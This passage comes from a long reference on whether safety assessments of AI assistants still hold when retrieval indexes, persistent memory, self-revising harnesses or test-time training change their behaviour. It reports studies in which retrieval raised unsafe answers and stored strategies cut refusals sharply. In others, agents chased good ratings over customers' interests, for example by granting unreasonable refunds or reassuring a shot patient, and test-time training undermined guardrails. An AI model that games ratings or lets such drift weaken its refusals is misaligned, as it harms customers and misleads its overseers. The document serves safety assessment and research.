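- A new embedding model gives every passage a new vector and can reorder all of them. The operator has to rebuild the whole index, since vectors from two different models aren't comparable. Lewis and colleagues avoided this cost by training only the part that encodes questions. The index stayed fixed, but the ranking could still change.
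- A new ranking method might count shared words instead of comparing vectors, or add a second model that reorders the results.
- A different *k* changes how many passages the model gets. With four, the headphones exception would be back in the input.

Live web search is the hardest case. The search company adds pages and adjusts its ranking, and site owners edit their pages. Neither the shop nor the model's provider has a fixed copy of the index, so neither can hash it or restore last month's version.

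### Safety with and without retrieval

The shop loses a pair of headphones when it gives a wrong refund. Researchers have instead mostly studied whether retrieval makes a model more likely to answer harmful questions.

The best-known study, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia. A safety classifier judged the answers. Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers, for example, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. To check whether dangerous information in Wikipedia explained the increase, An and colleagues separated the results by whether the retrieved paragraphs were harmful. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

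| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Harmful documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were rare. About 95% of the retrieved sets of documents were harmless, and 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when it was given one of these sets. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The models without retrieval got a different instruction, which weakens the comparison. Some of the rise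 in unsafe answers may come from telling a model to answer from sources, which is unlike the situations in its safety training.

Gemma-7B's good result is misleading. The model also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs it received, so it looked safe largely because it was bad at using documents. A more capable successor could lose that apparent safety.

The main follow-up only partly confirms the finding about harmless documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. They chose the documents themselves, so search quality could not affect the results. Related documents without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful responses for Qwen-2.5-7B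 and slightly raised it for Phi-4. The other three models stayed near their rates without documents or fell below them. Random documents gave the safest results for every model, partly because the models replied that the documents didn't contain the answer. Longer input alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increases.

These conditions are also closer to the shop's situation, because they vary the documents while retrieval stays on. With the same weights, Ministral-3-8B gave the correct answer to 18.8% of the harmful questions when it had related articles, and to 90.7% when the article with the answer was among them. The models' safety ranking without documents also did not predict their ranking with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five without retrieval and the least safe with related documents.

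The study tested fairly small models in a single run, and it left out commercial ones because the questions would break their terms of service. The three automated judges agreed only moderately. Still, the study supports its conclusion well that safety tests without retrieval don't transfer to systems with retrieval, since all five models became more harmful when the documents contained the answer.

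Some systems let the model decide whether to search, and when it doesn't, the documents in the index can't affect its answer. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested models with a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia. An 8-billion-weight Mistral model gave harmful answers to 1.9% of one set of requests by itself and 11.2% as a search agent. Qwen-2.5-14B showed no clear rise (8.8% by itself and 7.9% as an agent), but reached 17.3% when the software inserted documents every time.

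*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) included tests with live web search. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% and 63% with two web agents. The margins of error were about nine points, and on another set the web agents refused at least as often as the Wikipedia one. The evidence that retrieval lowers refusals is therefore clearer than the evidence that the open web lowers them further. With a small Llama model, a single retrieved document was enough to lower refusals, and better search results changed little. An and colleagues also found that one document could reduce safety, but in their tests more documents tended to reduce it further. If so, inserting a fourth passage to fix the headphones answer might weaken refusals elsewhere.

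Checking the documents isn't enough to prevent this. When Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the search results of a 7-billion-weight agent, its rate of harmful answers on the first set of requests fell only from 36.3% to 35.2%. Training the model for safety while it used search brought the rate down to 0.2%. The same training left a 3-billion-weight model at 15.0%, so the method may not work equally well on all models.

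In the shop's case, most of this evidence applies to customers who ask for something harmful. Yu and colleagues compared one model's answers to 250 harmless prompts with and without web search and found no significant difference in safety. None of these experiments tested refund mistakes, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded privacy because their documents were already public. The shop's old tickets may contain names and addresses. If the assistant retrieved one of these tickets for the wrong customer, that alone could explain the leak in June.

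### Is the index input or part of the system?

One view is that the index is input data, like customer messages. An assessor tests a varied sample of messages and draws a conclusion about the rest, without demanding a new safety report for every message. The same could work for documents. The shop might take 60 typical documents, add each one separately to a copy of the index, and rerun its refund questions. If no answer changes for the worse, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such documents would cause a wrong answer to those questions.

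This works when the corpus is stable and the task is narrow. The bank assistant in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) comes close. It searches about 700 policy documents to handle simulated customers' requests, and over four attempts at each of 97 tasks its success rate stayed flat. Tablan and colleagues work for a company that sells memory for AI agents, so a flat baseline suits their argument, but it is also what one would expect when neither the weights nor the documents change. (If the assistant writes its own notes into the store, the documents no longer stay fixed.)

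The sampling argument is weaker for a more open corpus. If a shop uploads 200 documents a month, ten of them could still cause errors under a 5% bound. The bound also applies only to documents like those in the sample, added one at a time. Outsiders can plant documents in an open corpus. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) observes that a fixed corpus, by contrast, has sources that operators know in advance and that few people can write to.

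The other view is that the index is part of the system and needs versioning. The shop chooses its documents, unlike its customers' messages, and a bad document affects everyone whose question retrieves it until someone notices. This view fits best where the corpus is open and the advice has serious consequences, as with an assistant that answers questions about drug doses from newly published papers. Sampling isn't enough there, even if the chance that a new document hides a warning is small. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, CERRE likewise treats new kinds of data that the first assessment didn't anticipate as a possible ground for reassessment.

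The drawback of versioning is that every upload creates a version nobody has assessed. If an index takes in news every few minutes, the operator can name each version but can't fully test it, as with Cursor's rapid releases. A shop could reasonably version its returns policy and test every edit, since a few pages determine most refunds, but treat product descriptions as input and test a sample of them. The old tickets fit neither group well, and the shop would do better to remove the personal details or leave the tickets out.

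### What snapshots and test questions can show

Along with the documents, a useful index version records the splitting rule, the embedding model, the ranking settings and *k*, because a change to any of these can produce a different input from identical files. If the shop also logs which passages went into each answer, it can investigate the June leak by restoring the index from that day, asking the question many times, then removing the suspect ticket and asking again. If the address appears only when the ticket is in the index, that ticket is the source.

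A snapshot can't show how the system will behave with documents that are added later. A correct index also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Tablan and colleagues report that the best models in the banking test solved only about 40% of the tasks, even when the prompt contained the necessary documents.

With live web search, the shop can save the pages behind each answer but not the index they came from. It can then rerun the same question on the saved pages, but a slightly different question might have retrieved pages that nobody saved. If an answer changes with live search but not with the saved pages, the cause is probably the web or the search engine, not the model. Researchers face a similar trade-off. Zhan and colleagues used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which makes their tests easier to repeat, but they acknowledge that it may not represent the open web. Yu and colleagues tested on the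 real web, which nobody can recreate exactly as it was at the time.

Fixed test questions can catch a reversal only if they include the right question. Old attack prompts are a particularly poor choice. An and colleagues developed prompts that got Llama-3-8B to answer requests it would otherwise refuse when it ran without retrieval, but most of these prompts failed once documents were in the input. An assessor who reran only those prompts would conclude that retrieval had made the model safer, although its answers to plain harmful questions had become less safe.

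For refunds, the shop can check the search as well as the answer. Staff can record which passage each test question needs for a correct answer, then look up that passage's rank after every upload. This is quick because the model doesn't have to generate anything. In the headphones example, the shop could have seen before uploading the ticket that the exception was in the last of the three places, and that any new passage scoring above 0.80 would push it out.

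## Do in-context learning and persistent memory change the system?

The shop's staff chose the documents in the retrieval index and can read them before they go live. With the memory feature they switched on in April, the assistant decides what to write, and its notes influence how it handles later conversations. The weights are unchanged, since the file still has the hash the assessors recorded, but lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the system has changed.

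### Learning from the input

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its input, with no change to its weights. Suppose the shop sorts complaints with its own codes, "R2" for damaged goods and "R5" for late parcels. The model was not trained on these codes. If staff put six labelled complaints in the input, followed by an unlabelled one, the model will usually give the right code. If they remove the six examples, it can no longer do the task. Researchers described this ability in GPT-3 in 2020.

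The same thing happens during an ordinary conversation. A customer who mentions an order number in the first message doesn't have to repeat it in the fifth, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model each time. The next customer's conversation starts without any of that text.

### How memory carries text forward

Persistent memory brings some of the text back. Xu and colleagues describe the usual loop. The system writes something to a store during one session, searches the store in a later session, and inserts what it finds into the model's input. If M_n is the store after *n* conversations, the loop has three steps:

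> m = select(M_n, u)
>
> y ~ F(W, s, r, m, t, g, u)
>
> M_(n+1) = write(M_n, u, y)

The second line is the function from the start of this reference. In the third line, the assistant's own output, y, goes into the store and can affect its later output, which makes memory different from an index of staff documents. One error can therefore lead to more. If the assistant wrongly pays a refund in April and writes "refund paid, customer happy", it may find that note in May, pay another wrong refund and write a second note.

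Much depends on how the developer builds each step. The memory product that Tablan and colleagues tested on a simulated bank assistant saves nothing until the conversation ends, so that a confident mistake can't enter the store partway through. The agent then reviews what happened and writes a rule of the form "when X, do Y". Other software rejects malicious or useless notes and merges duplicates. A system that saves memories automatically during a conversation has less protection. Xu and colleagues warn that such a system can let a prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into the input) affect every later conversation as well as the current one.

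The selection step can also change behaviour even when nobody has edited a note. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for a record that is still in the store but now ranks too low for the system to retrieve it. Suppose a shopper tells the assistant never to give her new address to the other person on her account. The assistant saves this as a note and obeys it for months. Once it has two hundred notes about her, the instruction may no longer be among the few notes that reach the model.

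### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents use their experience to revise their notes and also the software around the model. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for this. The system must use feedback from its own runs to construct or select revisions, and later runs must load the revisions it accepts. Adding entries to a log under fixed rules doesn't meet these conditions, but learning a reusable procedure can. A memory that holds lessons about when to pay refunds could therefore qualify, but one that holds only customers' delivery preferences would not.

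Wei and colleagues divide the revisions into two kinds. Some change text that the model interprets, such as instructions and stored experience. Others change code that the computer executes, such as a tool or the loop that decides when the agent stops. An assessor has reason to worry more about changes to code. A model may ignore a bad instruction, but a refund tool that no longer checks the order number will skip the check every time.

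Revising the harness can raise ability a great deal. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of work with spreadsheets, the small model GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.9% with its initial harness and 77.6% after a method called HarnessOpt had revised the harness and added a written skill. The larger GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% with its own initial harness. If an assessor had concluded from the first score that the small model was too weak for some task, the conclusion would have been unsafe within a few rounds of revision, with the same weights. (GPT-5.5 improved too, to 85.8%.)

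An agent that revises itself needs a way to tell good revisions from lucky ones. Wei and colleagues derive a rule for this. Suppose the agent compares up to K candidate revisions in each of T rounds, and tests them in each round on *m* tasks that nobody has used before. With probability 1 − q, no candidate's true change in error rate is worse than the measured change by more than

> √(2 ln(KT/q) / m)

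With 5 candidates, 20 rounds and q = 0.05, the margin is √(15.2/m), so the agent would need about 6,100 new test tasks before accepting a revision that appears to cut errors by five percentage points. It would need as many again for the next round, and the shop has far fewer. Reusing old tasks would reduce the number of new ones needed, but it would break the guarantee because the agent has already shaped its revisions to fit them. The rule also concerns the average over all tasks, so a revision could pass while making the assistant worse at protecting addresses.

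### Is stored text learning?

In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of legal definitions of AI agents, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that in-context learning and persistent memory do not change the system. They object to official guidance such as that of the New South Wales government, which describes an agent as something that "adapts continuously through learning". They say that the usual agent has a frozen model, and software pastes old text into its new input. Because the model's parameters don't change, this isn't learning in the machine-learning sense. A law that treats it as learning might require a company to recertify a product "when in reality the system has not changed at all". It might also overlook the developer's decisions about what to store and retrieve.

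The practical warning is sound, because nobody could offer a memory feature if every note about a shopper required a new certificate. But unchanged parameters don't prove that the system is unchanged, and other parts of the same article count against that inference. Osmond and Jego criticise the G7 for concentrating on models when an agent's powers come from the software and permissions around them. They hold that a company that puts an open model in a loop and connects it to a live database "has fundamentally altered the system's agency", although the model's weights are unchanged. If new tools can alter a system without changing the weights, it is hard to see why new memories never could. Osmond and Jego might answer that tools are part of the design and notes are only data. That distinction works for a note that a shopper "prefers email", but not for an agent that writes its own tools.

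As the first section described, Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that memory does not change the model but allow that it may adapt the system. They also report a broader reading from the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that responded to the European Commission's work on defining AI systems. The institute discussed whether "adaptiveness after deployment", a phrase in the AI Act's definition, could include a chatbot adjusting its answers to earlier messages in a conversation. Pacchiardi and colleagues reject the idea that such adjustment adapts the model, as they do for memory. At the institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025), the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos warned that an ambiguous definition could have unintended consequences. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, which draws on a review of 896 academic papers, finds that neither "AI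 model" nor "AI system" has a clear, consistent definition.

Engineers have the same argument in different words. Xu and colleagues compare agent memory to a diary, which helps only someone who consults it. Without its notes, the model is exactly as competent as it was on its first day. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that memory can be a form of learning and that the test is whether it improves later actions. It proposes comparing an agent that keeps its accumulated memory with an identical one whose memory has been reset.

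Both sides rely on the same experiment, running the agent with and without its notes. Suppose the score with notes rises over a month and the score without them stays flat. Xu and colleagues would conclude that the model has learned nothing, though they accept that the model and memory together have improved. Their opponents would call that improvement learning. An assessor doesn't need to decide whether it counts as learning, because customers use the agent with its notes.

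### Context as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn et al., 2025) also gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a model will behave the same as long as its weights don't change. It shows that adding text to a model's input has the same effect on its output as a particular change to its weights.

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, a step called attention gathers information from the other tokens and passes a list of numbers to a small network, which begins by multiplying the list by a matrix W. Let *a* be the list for the current token when some piece of text is missing from the input, and *a* + *d* the list when the text is there. The aim is to find a change to the matrix, ΔW, that has the same effect as the missing text:

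> Needed: (W + ΔW)a = W(a + d), which means ΔW a = Wd
>
> Choose: ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (aᵀa)
>
> Check: ΔW a = Wd (aᵀa) / (aᵀa) = Wd

Here aᵀ is the list *a* written as a row, and aᵀa is the sum of its squared entries, which must not be zero. The rest of the block receives the same numbers either way, so it produces the same output. Because ΔW is one column multiplied by one row, it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Dherin and colleagues prove that no change with a smaller sum of squared entries would give the rest of the block the same numbers.

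These three lines leave out some features of real transformers. The full version adds a second correction to each block, and in a ten-layer transformer the two ways of computing the result agreed to about six decimal places. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to a block like those in Google's Gemma models.

The fine-tuning studies showed that even a rank-one adapter can change behaviour considerably. Such an adapter is fixed, but the ΔW in the formula changes with every token because it contains *a*.

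A small example makes the difference visible. Let W be the matrix that leaves every list as it is, and let *a* = (1, 2) and *d* = (0.5, 0). The formula gives a ΔW with 0.1 and 0.2 in its top row and zeros below. Applied to (1, 2), the top row gives

> 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5

as it should. Applied to a different token, with *a* = (2, −1), it gives

> 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0

so the change does nothing for that token, although the same piece of text might matter to it a great deal. A shopper's notes therefore can't generally be replaced exactly by one adapter. They act like a new adapter for every token the model processes. Dherin and colleagues did find a single fixed change that came close, by fitting it to as many as 100 sample inputs, but only in a one-layer transformer that predicted points on a line. That is a long way from a chatbot.

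The result is also too general to settle the dispute. The formula works for any text, and even for an untrained model with random weights. A message of "Hello" has an equivalent weight change, so if that were enough to make a new system, the shop would have a new one with every message. The mathematics does show that an unchanged weights file does not guarantee unchanged behaviour. An assessor still has to determine how large the text's effect is and how long the text stays.

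### How much stored corrections can help

Tablan and colleagues measured the effect of memory on the bank assistant, whose success rate stayed flat without it. They ran the same four rounds of 97 tasks with memory on. The memory started empty, and the assistant finished each round before starting the next. After each failure, the evaluation software gave the assistant the correct sequence of actions, and the assistant wrote one rule for later use. In another version, tested on one model, the assistant learned only whether it had succeeded. Each score is the share of attempts that succeeded.

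| Model | No memory | Own notes, outcome only | Own notes, with corrections | Other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.170 | 0.289 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.248 | Not tested | 0.397 | 0.314 |

Sonnet improved between rounds, as one would expect if the notes caused the improvement. With corrections, it solved 26 tasks in the first round, close to the 22 it solved without memory. In the fourth round, it solved 48. The 95% interval for its overall gain is 0.088 to 0.211, so chance in the selection of tasks probably doesn't explain the gain.

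The last column comes from a second experiment, in which each model read the other's finished notes and could not add to them. Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, and better than Sonnet did without notes (0.289 against 0.248). Someone choosing between the two by their scores without notes would pick Sonnet, but which model does better could depend on the notes each one is given.

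The improvement wasn't always stable. When Mistral Large had corrections and solved a task, it failed the same task on the next attempt about 35% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how much memory helps. The corrections were always right, and the assistant repeatedly met the same 97 situations, while real customers bring new problems. Tablan and colleagues reasonably argue that the assistant didn't just store answers, since the simulated customer's wording varied and the notes helped a different model. But they acknowledge that they didn't test new types of task. They ran each condition once, in one field, and have a commercial interest in the result. They also measured success at the bank's tasks, which doesn't show whether the assistant became more or less safe.

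### How memory can weaken refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds, summarising useful strategies as it went. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, first without those strategies in its input and then with them.

| | Refused | Harmful request succeeded |
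|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With stored strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With stored strategies and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |

On a quarter of the requests in the second row, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The warning in the third row was to treat memories as references and make an independent decision. It helped, but the agent's behavior was still far from where it had started.

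The agent built this memory from legitimate work, and no attacker planted anything in it. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that the agent relied too uncritically on past experience, which is the likely explanation. They compared the agent with and without the strategies but not with an equal amount of unrelated text, so the extra text may account for part of the drop. The result also comes from one model with one way of writing notes. Even so, a fall of 45 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and a safety test of the model without the memory would have produced the 99.4% figure.

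Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with past actions and the ratings they had earned, and gave seven models a new request to handle. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had earned good ratings over what served the customer or the company in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the models put ratings first. A warning reduced the average rate of such choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the percentages measure how models respond to misleading experience, not how often real experience misleads them.

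To see how the problem develops, they also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and asked ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. With only ten questions per test, one changed answer moves the rate of safe answers by ten percentage points, so the exact curve is unreliable. The cause found in the logs is more informative, because it is a single, ordinary event. By contrast, safety declined gradually when models in the same study trained on their own data.

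Agents that edit their harness had a similar problem. In one test, software spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for ordinary programming problems. An engineer would have had little reason to object to the resulting workflow, in which the agent wrote three solutions and a further step selected one. But the refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which can be the most dangerous one when the request is for malware.

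In 25 further cases, agents created a tool for one job and reused it for a riskier one. On average across eight leading models, 65.5% of these cases ended unsafely, sometimes because the tool was faulty and sometimes because the agent skipped a check when using a sound tool. One agent made a tool that found names and phone numbers in customer data, then used it on medical records, where it missed the ages and postcodes that can also identify a patient. The tool hadn't changed between the two jobs, so comparing its code before and after would not have revealed the problem.

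### One conversation

The January assessment normally covers a single conversation, provided the testers included conversations like it. They tried many inputs on an assistant with particular weights and configuration, and a customer's conversation is one more input. Any change the customer causes in the assistant's behaviour ends with the session.

Exceptions usually arise because a conversation is long. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites work in which performance fell sharply as the input grew, even within the model's official length limit. Very long conversations also trigger compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on behaviour. If the January testers stopped after ten messages and some customers send eighty, the report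 is weak evidence of how the system behaves at the eightieth. The shop can find its longest conversations in the logs and test at that length, with compaction switched on.

### Memory that lasts

With persistent memory, the assistant each customer uses becomes less like the one the assessors tested. If they tested a shop's assistant with an empty memory, their results apply to a shopper's first visit. By her twentieth visit, the memory contains notes that no assessor has read and that differ from every other shopper's. A shop with 10,000 returning shoppers has 10,000 slightly different assistants with the same weights and system prompt.

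Most of the differences will be trivial, such as a preferred delivery day. To look for the others, the shop can take a sample of accounts and ask each assistant the refund and privacy questions with the shopper's notes in place, then ask a reset copy without notes the same questions. If wrong refunds occur in 2% of answers without notes and 9% of answers with them, the notes are the likely cause, and staff can look for the ones responsible. The sample should include old and new accounts, and the shop should repeat the test, because Shao and colleagues' agent would have passed at round 50 and failed at round 60.

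A memory that all shoppers share, like the one in Tablan and colleagues' product, is easier to test because there is only one memory to check. It is also more dangerous because one unreasonable refund with a five-star rating could affect how the assistant treats every shopper the next day. The shop can reduce that risk by holding new shared rules in a queue until the assistant has passed the refund and privacy questions with those rules in its input.

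## What if the weights change only while the model answers?

Suppose the shop keeps one dated snapshot, attaches no adapter and switches the memory off. If the system uses test-time training, it updates some weights for each message, so every answer could still come from weights that nobody has tested.

### Training on the question

The procedure has five steps:

1. The system takes the input, *d*, and builds a small training set from it.
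2. It calculates a loss on that set. Nobody has supplied the right answer, so the loss is usually self-supervised, meaning that the target comes from the input itself. A language model can, for example, try to predict each word of the customer's message from the words before it.
3. It takes a few gradient steps on some of the weights, which turns W into temporary weights, W_d.
4. It answers with W_d.
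5. It discards W_d and restores W, or keeps W_d as the starting point for the next input.

The software updates the weights with the same arithmetic a provider uses to retrain a model, but the data may be a single message and the result may last for seconds. Text in the input already acts like a temporary change to the weights, but in this case the software actually changes them.

### Three designs

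A vision model that learned from clear photographs does badly in fog. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) lets such a model adjust itself as the foggy pictures arrive. It minimises the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p log p, which measures how uncertain they are. A 60/40 split between "dog" and "wolf" has an entropy of 0.67, and a 90/10 split has 0.33. Tent changes only the scales and shifts that follow each normalisation step, less than 1% of the parameters, and each update takes effect on the next batch of pictures. On a set of artificially corrupted photographs, its error was 44.0%, against 49.9% for a method that updated only the normalisation statistics. But a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. When a model trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

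Another design trains a temporary adapter for each task. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied it to ARC, a set of grid puzzles that preceded the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle has two to seven worked examples of a hidden rule. The software hides each example in turn and trains a LoRA adapter to help the model predict it from the others. Flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids gives up to 250 training items. The model then attempts the real question. On 80 puzzles, this raised a small model's accuracy from 5% to 29%. An 8-billion-weight model reached 53.0% on the full public validation set, a strong result for an open model in 2024. The adapters were quite specific, since one adapter shared by all the puzzles solved seven fewer of the 80. Another ARC system, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), restarted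 from the same base model for every puzzle and needed 12 to 51 seconds of training each time. *ARCANA* (2026) still trains an adapter per task for the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

The remaining design builds the updates into the model. Some of its layers have "fast weights", w, which change as the model reads, while the "slow weights" stay fixed after ordinary training. For each token, as *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) sets out, the layer computes a key k (what to file the information under), a value v (the information) and a query q (a request for earlier information). It then updates the fast weights and uses them:

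> w_t = w_(t−1) − η ∇L(f(k_t), v_t)
>
> output = f(q_t), using w_t

A toy layer has one fast weight, w, which starts at 0. Its f multiplies the input by w, its loss is half the squared error, and η is 0.25. A token with key 2 and value 6 gives a slope of (0 − 6) × 2 = −12, so w becomes 3, and a query of 2 now returns 6. The next token has key 1 and value 1. Its slope is (3 − 1) × 1 = 2, so w falls to 2.5 and the same query returns 5. The layer stores both pairs in one number, so storing the second made its recall of the first less accurate. Real layers have far more fast weights, but their memory is also fixed in size.

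Early versions updated the fast weights about every 16 tokens, according to *tttLRM* (2026), and a later one uses chunks of up to a million tokens. Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni presented in 2025, belongs to this family. Such layers mostly replaced attention, so developers had to build a model around them. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) instead turns existing layers of a language model into fast weights. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes TTT-E2E, a method that trains some of a transformer's weights on a long document while the model reads it. As the text grew to 128,000 tokens, accuracy stayed stable and the time per token stayed constant. Other layers are kept fixed to preserve what the model learned before release, according to TechTalks' *How test-time training allows models to ‘learn’ long documents* (2026).

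Fast-weight models are easier to assess because the update is part of running the model, so any ordinary test includes it. But an operator can add Tent or a per-task adapter to a model that assessors tested without it.

### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) goes a step further with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. The software fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the text. During training, reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

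| Training before the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

The model in the table has seven billion weights, so matching GPT-4.1's lessons was a respectable result. SEAL also succeeded in 72.5% of attempts on a few ARC puzzles, but the researchers had picked puzzles they knew test-time training could solve.

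SEAL's changes are meant to persist. When the researchers applied one self-edit after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. This is ordinary forgetting, but it is harder to deal with because the model chose the training data. If the shop's assistant summarised the returns policy as "30 days for all items" in a self-edit, it would train the mistake about headphones into its weights, and restoring the correct document would not remove it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the software around the model, but both studies restrict self-edits to training data and settings.

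### When updates build up

Wang and colleagues let Tent keep adapting for as long as data arrives. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested continued adaptation on a stream of 7.5 million images whose corruption changes gradually, for example from fog to rain. Earlier tests used streams a tenth as long. The table gives average accuracy for several methods. ETA trains only on confident and varied predictions, and EATA also penalises moving far from the original weights.

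| Method | Shorter stream | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% |
| Reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% |

ETA's results should worry an assessor, because it more than doubled the unadapted model's accuracy on the shorter stream but was close to useless on the medium long stream. EATA kept working on that stream but did worse than no adaptation when the researchers used a different type of vision model. Simply restoring the original weights at regular intervals beat every other method in the table.

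The collapse comes from a feedback loop. The model treats its own guesses as correct and trains on them, so a slight preference for one answer reinforces itself. Eventually the model can give every picture the same label, as *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) reports. Collapse is more likely under some conditions that are normal outside a laboratory. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists mixed kinds of corruption, images that arrive one at a time, and runs in which some classes are much more common than others.

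A newer study, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), found no collapse. Tent's accuracy on one kind of corruption even rose from 74.37% to 76.37% when that corruption returned. But its stream had 256 batches, while Press and colleagues' streams had about 117,000, so the two results don't really conflict.

Resets also have drawbacks. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) object that resets on a fixed schedule happen regardless of the actual risk of collapse, and that a full reset discards useful learning, so accuracy drops sharply after each one. Their method measures how concentrated the predictions are on a few classes. When the concentration exceeds its running average, the software resets the layers nearest the output, and more of them if the problem is severe. This is better for accuracy but makes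 assessment harder, because a partial reset leaves a mixture of original and adapted layers that differs from both the model the assessors tested and the one running just before the reset.

### What safety tests have found

Accuracy on blurred photographs is weak evidence of whether a model will refuse harmful requests. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested seven open language models on 50 harmful requests, with ten answers to each. They trained each model on the request alone, with no harmful examples, and restored the weights afterwards. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 4% to 17% on average. It barely changed for the two largest models, which have 32 and 70 billion weights.

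The share depended on the number of training steps but did not rise steadily with it. For Qwen3-8B, it went from 0% to 16% after one step but was only 2% after five. Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, so some of this is probably noise. In a separate test through a commercial fine-tuning service, training on the bare request had no effect on either of two models. An attacker who could also supply the training examples got harmful answers to nearly every request from most of the models. There is evidence that harmless use of the method weakens safety, but only for smaller models. The evidence about deliberate misuse is much stronger.

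Antonelli and colleagues also found that over-trained models sometimes produced gibberish that began like a helpful answer, and an automated judge scored it as harmful. The researchers counted this gibberish as safe, which makes their figures more credible.

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studies weight updates that carry over from one question to the next. The model answers a question 64 times, the software treats the most common answer as correct, and training rewards the responses that agree with it. After 250 steps on mathematics problems, five small models were mostly about as likely to answer harmful requests as before. Adding 50 ordinary instruction-following prompts made the three models whose results are shown in the paper more likely to comply with harmful requests, apparently because the training rewarded compliance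 in general. When the researchers added harmful prompts, the training usually strengthened whichever response was already more common, refusal or compliance, and the models lost some of their gains in mathematics.

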